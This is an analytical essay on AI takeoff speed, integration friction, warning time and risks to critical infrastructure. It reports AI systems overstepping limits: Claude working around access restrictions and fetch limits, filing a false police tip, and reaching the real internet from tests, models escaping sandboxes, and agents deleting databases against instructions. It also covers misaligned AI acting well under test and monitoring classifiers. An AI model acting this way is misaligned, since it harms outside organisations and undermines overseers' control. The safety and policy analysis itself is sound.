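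The size of the effect surprised close observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, which projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A six-month trend is weak evidence for that forecast, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

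Counting code gives a less reliable answer. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code was worth as much as before, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work takes as long as it used to. Researchers could then have produced eight times as much useful code only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time. Since that is implausible, either code can replace some of the other work, perhaps by making it easy to try an idea instead of debating it, or much of the additional code is worth less.

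Google has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu was also giving an interview about a product line, whereas the October report had to support a safety conclusion.

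Agents are still weak at open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues found in July 2026 and the research group Epoch AI found in October, but models' research judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If this continues, the bottleneck in research will shrink even if hospitals and councils don't change how they work.

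The evidence so far fits the joint prediction that partial automation speeds up research without an explosion. However, doubling the pace, which would fit ten years of progress into five, is near the upper limit of what "not dramatically" can reasonably mean.

### Why laboratories still need customers

Slow integration can affect AI labs' budgets. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute. A customer that takes two years to approve an agent pays nothing for it during that time, which delays revenue the lab could spend on compute.

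Slow integration may delay capability takeoff only a little. Suppose a laboratory could quadruple its compute every year if its customers adopted AI quickly, but can only triple it because they adopt AI slowly. After two years it would have 9 times its original compute instead of 16, which puts it about five months behind. After five years it would be about a year behind. Slow integration would have to reduce growth much more than this to delay capability takeoff by a decade.

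Uncertainty about demand may hurt AI laboratories more than slow demand itself, because they have to order compute before they know what customers will spend. Todd puts Anthropic's long-run revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If a company growing tenfold a year buys compute for next year's expected demand and the demand comes a year late, it will have a tenth of the revenue it planned for. This is why Amodei said in February 2026 that buying for the fastest scenario could bankrupt Anthropic. A laboratory could plan around the wait if it knew every customer would take exactly three years, but if it thinks the wait might be anything from six months to five years, it has to order cautiously and may then have too little compute for research even if customers arrive early.

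Several things weaken the link between customer adoption and AI research. Investors can pay for compute years before customers do, as long as they still expect the revenue to come. Google can fund research from its advertising business. Revenue also comes disproportionately from programmers and start-ups, who adopt AI early, so a laboratory loses little when a council takes three years to decide. In the short run, slow adoption can even help research by leaving more chips free for experiments, until the laboratory has to pay for them. And if METR is right that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, laboratories can progress in ways that depend less on sales.

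### What the growth models assume

Several formal models combine AI research, investment and the wider economy. They differ most in their assumptions about what happens between when AI becomes able to do a task and when it starts doing it.

In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, spending on chips and research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As it rises, AI can do more tasks, including some in AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster still. Davidson counts AI as "readily" able to do a task if an organisation could profitably integrate it with less than a year's work. The model assumes that AI then takes over the task once there is enough compute to run it. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory but poor for a hospital, so Davidson had to estimate impact takeoff separately. Customers matter in the model mainly through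 investment, because it assumes that spending on training speeds up once AI has shown its economic value.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) connects a similar loop to the whole economy. Investors decide how much to spend on compute based on the returns they expect, and AI can do a task once total effective compute passes that task's threshold. The model makes sudden jumps in investment expensive, but in its basic form no firm has to redesign its work or wait for a regulator. Growth can then rise far above historical rates even while people still do many tasks. GATE is therefore most useful for studying what AI could do to an economy that adopted it readily.

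The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti project a much slower takeoff in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. In their model, fitted to American economic history, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

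A small example shows why weak links matter so much. Let *s* be the share of tasks that AI does, measured by what they originally cost, and let *a* and *b* be how many times more productive the automated and manual tasks have become. For a moderate degree of weak links (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output relative to the start is:

output = 1 / (*s*/*a* + (1 − *s*)/*b*)

If *b* stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law again. Suppose each year automated tasks become ten times more productive, while manual ones improve by 2%.

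| Growth in output | AI does half of the tasks | AI does 95% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 85% | 594% |
| Year 2 | 11% | 150% |
| Year 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Year 4 | 2% | 4% |

In both cases growth falls back towards 2%, the pace of the manual tasks, however fast the AI improves. By then, output has roughly doubled in the first case and risen more than twentyfold in the second. Weak links limit output, but the limit is very high if few tasks remain manual. The example also assumes that workers don't switch tasks. If everyone whose task was automated in the first case moved to the remaining half, output could roughly quadruple instead of doubling.

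Integration friction lowers the ceiling because a task that AI could do still counts as manual until an organisation lets AI do it. It also slows workers' move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's figures are a sensible baseline if automation continues roughly as it has in the past, but a weak guide if AI can do nearly every task and firms adopt it within a few years.

### How far users fall behind

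The deployment gap depends on how quickly AI improves and how long organisations take to install it. If the capability of the best AI doubles every *d* years and a firm needs *L* years to integrate the model it chose at the start, then on the day the firm finishes:

gap = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If AI capability doubles every six months, it will double six times during a three-year integration project, so the best AI available at the end will be 64 times as capable as the one the firm has just installed.

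The six months is an assumption, but METR's measurements of time horizons can replace it. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The Next Web reports that the horizon doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven months earlier. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though it expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

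| Time to integrate | Doubling every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 years | 35 | 64 | 512 |

A gap of 512 means that the newer AI can complete software tasks 512 times as long with even odds of success, not that it is 512 times as useful. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a little over two years later, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is at least 240 times as long. A firm that began a three-year project built around Opus 3 when it came out would not finish until March 2027.

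The doubling time is also less certain for the newest models, because 16 hours was near the limit of what METR could measure. These time horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which few businesses would accept for work such as payroll. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is always much shorter and is a better guide to how much work an agent can do without review. If a job requires near-perfect reliability, the newer model's advantage may be much smaller than the table suggests, at least until it becomes reliable enough to do the job alone.

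### Why the gap can close suddenly

The calculation assumes that a firm is stuck with the model it chose at the start. Firms that installed ERP software usually were stuck with it, because replacing the package meant repeating most of the project. A language model is easier to replace. It takes in text and images and produces text or commands, so a newer model can usually use the same connections to the firm's data, the same logins and the same approval rules. Engineers rerun the firm's tests with the new model, adjust some instructions and switch over.

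Suppose a firm has spent three years connecting an agent to its systems, and the agent's model is now 512-fold behind the latest one on METR's measure. If the firm can then switch to the latest model in a month, the gap falls to about 1.2-fold. METR's fixed research task gives a small example of the gain from switching, since a newer model made participants much faster.

Across an economy, the effect could look like a long stall followed by a jump. Thousands of firms might spend three years connecting agents that are too unreliable to do whole jobs, and their output would barely change. When a reliable enough model came out, they could all start using it within a few months because the integration would already be done. Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" depends on a new kind of agent that needs little integration, but swapping better models into existing connections could produce a similar jump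 even if integration stayed slow. The number of firms with working connections would then be a better leading indicator than the profit they have made from them.

Not every firm could switch that quickly. A new model makes different mistakes, so a hospital would want to repeat its validation. A bank that had given its agent wide access because the old model couldn't do much with it would have to reconsider that access for a stronger one. Price can also slow adoption. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from August on this problem. If every connected firm wanted the new model in the same month, laboratories that had ordered compute cautiously might also be unable to serve them all.

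Replacing an agent's model with a better one brings an immediate gain in tasks the agent already does or nearly does. Gains that depend on merging departments or changing what the firm sells would take longer, because a better model would not reorganise the firm, just as a better motor did not rearrange a factory.

### Where premise 4 holds

For capability takeoff, premise 4 is mostly false. The main AI labs already use their models to improve the next ones, and Anthropic seems to have sped up substantially while most of its potential customers were still running pilots. Slow customers could plausibly delay capability takeoff by months, or by a year or two if investors lost patience. A much longer delay would need a different cause, such as agents that never learn good research judgement, or skills that AI can only acquire inside ordinary workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about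 the workplace skills, but the record of ERP and EHR projects provides almost no evidence on this, because those projects were about deploying finished software, not about what a developer needs to learn from its users.

Economic takeoff depends on organisations putting AI to use, though new firms can replace some of the old ones. Friction and weak links make it unlikely that output will start doubling every year soon after AI can do most work. Davidson's guess of about ten years for impact takeoff is therefore more plausible for the whole economy than the two or three years that progress in a laboratory might suggest. Software and online services would be well ahead of hospitals and utilities.

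However, integration friction could make takeoff more likely to count as fast by delaying AI's economic effects. It can suppress the early growth that would produce the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, while connected firms prepare for a stronger model.

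## What slow integration does to warning time

Warning time is the time between the first clear public sign of a danger and the point after which nobody can prevent it. Slow integration can lengthen warning time by delaying harm that depends on wide use of AI, but it can also shorten warning time by delaying the small accidents and economic changes that would alert people.

### Two opposed effects

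Suppose AI that can cause noticeable small accidents exists in year 0, and AI that can cause irreversible harm exists in year 4. Integration may add further years before either has any effect outside the laboratory. Then:

warning time = 4 years + delay to the harm − delay to the first clear sign

| What integration delays | First clear sign | Too late to prevent the harm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
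| Nothing | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |
| The harm, by 3 years | Year 0 | Year 7 | 7 years |
| The sign, by 3 years | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| Both, by 3 years | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |
| The sign by 3 years, the harm by 3 months | Year 3 | Year 4¼ | 1¼ years |

If slow integration delays both the warning sign and the harm by three years, the warning time is still four years, but the dangerous system is only one year from existing when the sign appears. Governments would have little time to influence how developers build it and would have to rely on controlling its use.

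The last row of the table corresponds to Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", in which firms need years to install weak AI but only months to install strong AI. The better the new-hire argument fits the most capable agents, the more integration friction reduces warning time.

Slow integration can delay both the harm from AI and the warning signs that precede it. The delay in harm matters most when a catastrophe would require many organisations to depend on AI. For example, banks and power companies might all let similar agents run their operations, and the agents might fail together. The delay in warning signs matters most when a few copies of an AI could do the damage, perhaps by escaping from a laboratory and attacking other computers, because slow adoption by hospitals and councils wouldn't delay the attack. Late warning signs also matter more if people wait for accidents in ordinary firms before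 they act.

Accidents come later partly because agents are used less. If the use of agents triples every year, and friction keeps it at a tenth of what it would otherwise be, the first accident of a given kind should come about two years later.

### Economic output as an alarm

A sudden economic boom would be hard to miss, but it might come too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, made this argument in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come when a laboratory deploys a dangerous system, when it finishes training one, or years earlier. Faster growth and the point of no return may require different AI abilities, and the delay between ability and effect may also differ,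 so there is little reason to expect them at the same time.

AI can speed up the whole economy only once it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and firms have designed products and built factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. A misaligned AI might need even less. If it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, it would benefit from delay. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never showed up in economic output.

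Kokotajlo offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, about 150 years before growth in world output picked up sharply. But Kokotajlo cautions against relying heavily on such analogies, and accepts that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates.

The argument therefore shows that economic output is an unreliable warning sign, but not that disaster would come before the economic boom. Slow integration makes output a less reliable warning because it delays output growth much more than it delays work in laboratories.

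People can still get other warnings while growth is normal. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, deployment takes so long that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year only after the point of no return. By then everybody has been worried about AI for some time, because they have seen profitable uses of weaker systems, rapid research and many small failures. Kokotajlo would call this a slow takeoff because people had a chance to learn, although it is fast by Christiano's definition.

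### Why people may not agree on a warning

People may not act even on a sign that everybody can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did not react. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

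Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows the others have heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because people can dispute every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

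Even people inside a leading project can be badly wrong about how soon it will succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. People outside the project know less, and slow integration makes their knowledge worse, because the deployment gap leaves many office workers judging AI by tools well behind the best.

Events in 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. After several incidents that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or slowed some training and releases and signed a letter about "pacing" AI development, but neither stopped altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). AI companies can now express alarm in public without looking foolish, which one might not expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But there is still no agreement on which sign should make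 everyone stop.

### What self-driving cars taught

The opposing view is that gradual deployment produces small accidents, and that people learn from them how to prevent large ones. Self-driving cars are an example. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, while Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept growing.

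These lessons were usable because the accident happened on a public street, involved one car and exposed a fault that engineers could correct in all the others. The state could also halt the service at once. Disclosure was less dependable, and Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

The cars on the road were also close to the best the company had, and slow integration removes that advantage. A bank that finishes a three-year project may have an accident with a model that its developer replaced long ago. Some lessons would still apply, such as how much access to give an agent, but others might concern faults that newer models no longer have. Firms that replace their models often should learn more from gradual deployment, because their accidents will involve nearly current AI.

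A faulty car drives the same whether or not inspectors are watching, but a capable misaligned AI might behave well in tests and in minor jobs until it had more power. If so, years without serious accidents would be weak evidence of safety.

### When laboratories keep their best models to themselves

People outside a laboratory see its progress mainly when it releases a model. Suppose its best model doubles in capability every six months. If the laboratory releases each new model immediately, the public sees one doubling at a time. If it releases nothing for 18 months and then releases its latest model, the public sees an eightfold jump, although progress inside the laboratory was steady.

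Laboratories need sales to pay for computing power, so they have a strong reason not to hide their best models for long. However, Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. This safety measure limits early misuse, but it also means most people learn later what the models can do.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines what could go wrong before a company releases an AI system. It is by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour. If a company uses its best AI to automate its own research, a misaligned system could gain influence over its successors, or the company could gain enormous power, without the public noticing. Stix and colleagues recommend rules for which people and systems may use a model inside the company, and more disclosure to governments.

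California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also normally send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

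The law has three gaps that matter for warning time. The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can report an incident more than 15 days after it happens and still meet the deadline. The public does not see the summaries of internal use. And the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could fall outside it.

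A coalition of organisations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, complaining that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. It called for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

### Claude's actions on real websites

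An incident inside a laboratory can warn the public if the laboratory finds it and publishes it. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
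- It got around a token or fee that restricted access to data.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Most of the behaviours were forms of what it calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The best-documented case involves the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026),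 and reported the incident publicly two days after that.

The police had the false tip in the website's records, marked as spam, but had no sign that an AI had sent it. An organisation can therefore be affected by an AI's mistake and still be unable to warn anyone, because the logs that explain what happened are in the laboratory.

A laboratory can overlook an incident for months even when it has the logs. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three cases of Claude reaching the open internet (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR,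 and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

In those four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test had connected it to the real internet. Claude was also running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests. These incidents are therefore only modest evidence that Claude would knowingly break into real systems. The false tip is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic had asked the model to do tasks on real pages.

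The same events are much stronger evidence about oversight. Anthropic owned the models, ran or commissioned the tests and kept the records, yet took about seven months to find the January incident. It might have taken longer if OpenAI had not published its own failure and METR had not asked for transcripts.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten that delay. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that checks actions as they happen for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip, because the model was supposed to use real websites in that test. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations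 after the October findings.

These warnings appeared without any bank or hospital having to install anything. Finding and disclosing the incidents caused the delay, but took far less time than an enterprise rollout. Anthropic knew first, then the affected agencies and the White House, and finally the public. The public got fewer details because Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations to protect them.

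### How long institutions take to respond

A warning helps only if people have time to act on it. The intervals below suggest that making new rules takes much longer than finding an incident.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From discovering a critical incident to California's reporting deadline | 15 days |
| From the Cruise accident to the suspension of its permits | 22 days |
| From Claude's false tip to Anthropic's notifying the police | 81 days |
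| From Claude's January incident to Anthropic's finding it | About 7 months |
| From passage of the draft SAFE AI Act to the start of most measures | 18 months |

California could stop Cruise within weeks because the company already operated under a permit that the state could suspend. Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

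The draft SAFE AI Act has moved quickly by those standards. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by early December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

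If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of these measures would start in January 2029, about two and a half years after the incidents of July 2026. In the simple timeline above, that would be soon enough with four years of warning but too late with one. In the 18 months between the bill's passage and the start of the measures, METR's time horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, and about 23-fold if they doubled every four.

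The draft does have a faster route, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately after the bill became law. But somebody would have to notice the danger first, and most of the measures that would help officials do so start later. The White House can also act without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

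### Indicators that do not wait for diffusion

Governments could get earlier warning by tracking what happens inside laboratories, including with models that nobody outside can use. Useful indicators would include:

- **The abilities of the best internal model.** METR's time horizons are one possible measure. Tests only of released models can be months out of date.
- **How much AI speeds up AI research.** Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is an early example, though a company should not be the only judge of its own figures.
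- **The time between internal use and release.** If it grows, outsiders should expect larger jumps, and recent public models will be a poorer guide to what laboratories have.
- **The time taken to find and report an incident.** This is more informative than the number of incidents, which can rise simply because a laboratory searches harder.
- **The share of agents' risky actions that somebody could stop in time.** Reading the logs months later does not prevent harm.

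The figures would be comparable only if laboratories measured them in the same way, and outside auditors would need access to the underlying records. A laboratory that expected a bad result to halt its work would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

People could still argue about what each number meant. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary AI advance and training people to respond to it. Regulators could similarly announce, for example, that any laboratory that takes more than a week to discover that an agent has broken into an outside system must pause internal deployment. People could criticise the threshold, but they would be arguing about it before the emergency.

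## When alignment failures could first reach critical infrastructure

US law treats a system as critical infrastructure if losing it would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government groups these systems into 16 sectors, including energy, water, transport, health care, finance and information technology. A power grid, a hospital or a large cloud service would qualify, but a council's payroll normally wouldn't.

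Harm to critical infrastructure is an alignment failure if an AI system caused it by pursuing something its developers and users did not intend. For example, a water company might tell an agent to cut its electricity bill, and the agent might switch off the pumps that maintain pressure because nobody told it that pressure mattered. If the agent switched off the same pumps because it misread a broken sensor, that would be a malfunction, and if a criminal told it to do so, that would be misuse.

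Real cases are harder to classify. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's Kiro coding agent make some changes, and the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that this interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It also says the interruption affected one service, for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Human error may have given the agent the power to delete the environment, and the agent may then have used that power in a way nobody wanted. If so, this was a small alignment failure that ordinary access controls would have stopped.

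An AI system could reach critical infrastructure by being approved for use in control equipment, by gaining indirect access through office and supplier systems, or by breaking in directly over the internet. Integration friction affects these routes so differently that a single date for all three would be misleading.

### Approved use in control equipment

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids, water plants and trains. Engineers often sort a plant's computers into levels, from the sensors up to the office. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other US and allied agencies.

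| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that oversee a whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that work on reports, data and procedures |

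CISA tells operators that they almost certainly should not let language models make safety decisions in these environments. It also advises them to keep a person in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, and to send data out to the AI instead of giving it lasting access to the control network. If the AI fails, operators should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. The guidance is voluntary, so a water company could ignore it without breaking any rule.

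Slow replacement of equipment may delay AI more than the guidance does. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives operational technology a life of 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. If owners replaced a twelfth of their devices each year, and every new device from the start of 2027 contained AI, only a quarter of devices would have it by 2030 and half by 2033. Some owners may get AI without looking for it, as hospitals got Epic's sepsis predictor through software they already had. CISA notes that suppliers now build AI into some devices, and that these may need an internet connection to work. It recommends that buyers insist on a way to turn the AI off.

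Certification is another obstacle. The strictest level of the international safety standard IEC 61508 requires a continuously operating safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of such failures is below about 3/*n* per hour. Meeting the strictest limit would therefore take 300 million failure-free hours, which is 34,000 years on one machine or 34 years on a thousand. The least strict level allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which a thousand machines could demonstrate in under two weeks. Engineers avoid such long tests of ordinary software by examining its design, but nobody can yet inspect a large neural network that thoroughly. CISA considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational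 technology.

Most known uses of AI in power and water do not involve direct control. Staff at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant began using a language model in 2024 to search technical documents. PJM, which runs the largest US power grid, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on using AI to process applications from new power plants. DC Water in Washington has used AI to find sewer defects in video footage. A mistake in any of these uses could be expensive, but a person would have to act on it before it affected the supply. Where operators follow the guidance, a general AI agent is unlikely to run a grid or water plant on its own before the 2030s, though a narrow predictive model in a local controller could fail sooner.

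### Whether safety keeps AI slow

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are already strong limits on how fast AI is adopted wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to test for every situation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such work to stay slow, and they want regulators to add limits as new uses appear. For example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed.

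Waymo is a good test of this because its AI controls a dangerous machine in public. Google started the project in 2009, and in May 2024 Waymo was giving only about 50,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it now gives more than half a million. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

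On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It later issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, because they could enter closed lanes or fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). By November 30, one of the recalls still had no fix (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

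Waymo took about 15 years to develop its cars, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but its later growth does not. Once the cars worked, ridership grew tenfold in two and a half years. A robotaxi needs little integration because the passenger, the road and the destination stay the same. The recalls show the risk of growing this way, since Waymo had the same fault in every car it owned, while a human driver who misunderstands a hand signal endangers one car. The state could still take the cars off freeways without stopping them in cities, and nobody depended on them for water or electricity.

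Utah has found another way to move faster. On October 5 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), explains how supervision loosens:

- A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards.
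- After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

These stages depend on the number of patients, so at 50 patients a day the company would reach the last stage in ten days. Five hundred prescriptions without a serious error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.6%. That rate is reassuring for a short list of skin treatments, but not for a drug that could kill. To show at the same confidence that fatal mistakes were rarer than one in a thousand, Utah would need about 3,000 prescriptions without a fatal mistake.

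Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit therefore applies most strongly to equipment that owners seldom replace and can't safely experiment on. It is much weaker where a regulator lets a developer start with easy cases and expand. Approved AI should be making consequential decisions on its own in hospitals and transport years before it does so in power stations.

### Indirect access through offices and suppliers

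An agent could stop a pipeline without controlling it. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution and took five days to restart it. The attack was misuse by people, but an agent that damaged the same office systems by mistake could have forced the same decision.

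CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024 shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers, and it regularly sends them small files that describe new threats. One of these files made the software try to read data that did not exist, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

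Many of the affected organisations had spent years installing and testing the systems that failed. They could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program but not the type of file that caused the failure, so the friction that slowed the first installation didn't slow these later updates. Friction also slowed the repair, because somebody often had to restart each machine by hand and delete the file. Repairing 8.5 million machines at ten minutes each would take 1.4 million hours, or about 700 years of full-time work for one person.

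No AI agent caused the CrowdStrike crash, but an agent with permission to release updates at a similar supplier could cause a similar crash, even if no hospital or airline had approved an agent. This risk therefore depends more on how many changes agents can release without review than on how many power companies use agents. The risk can also grow without anyone granting new permissions, because a firm may put a stronger model into an existing agent and leave the old permissions in place.

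### What agents have broken so far

Agents have already destroyed a lot of data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In April 2026 another agent took seconds to delete the main database and then the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a report from October that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show.

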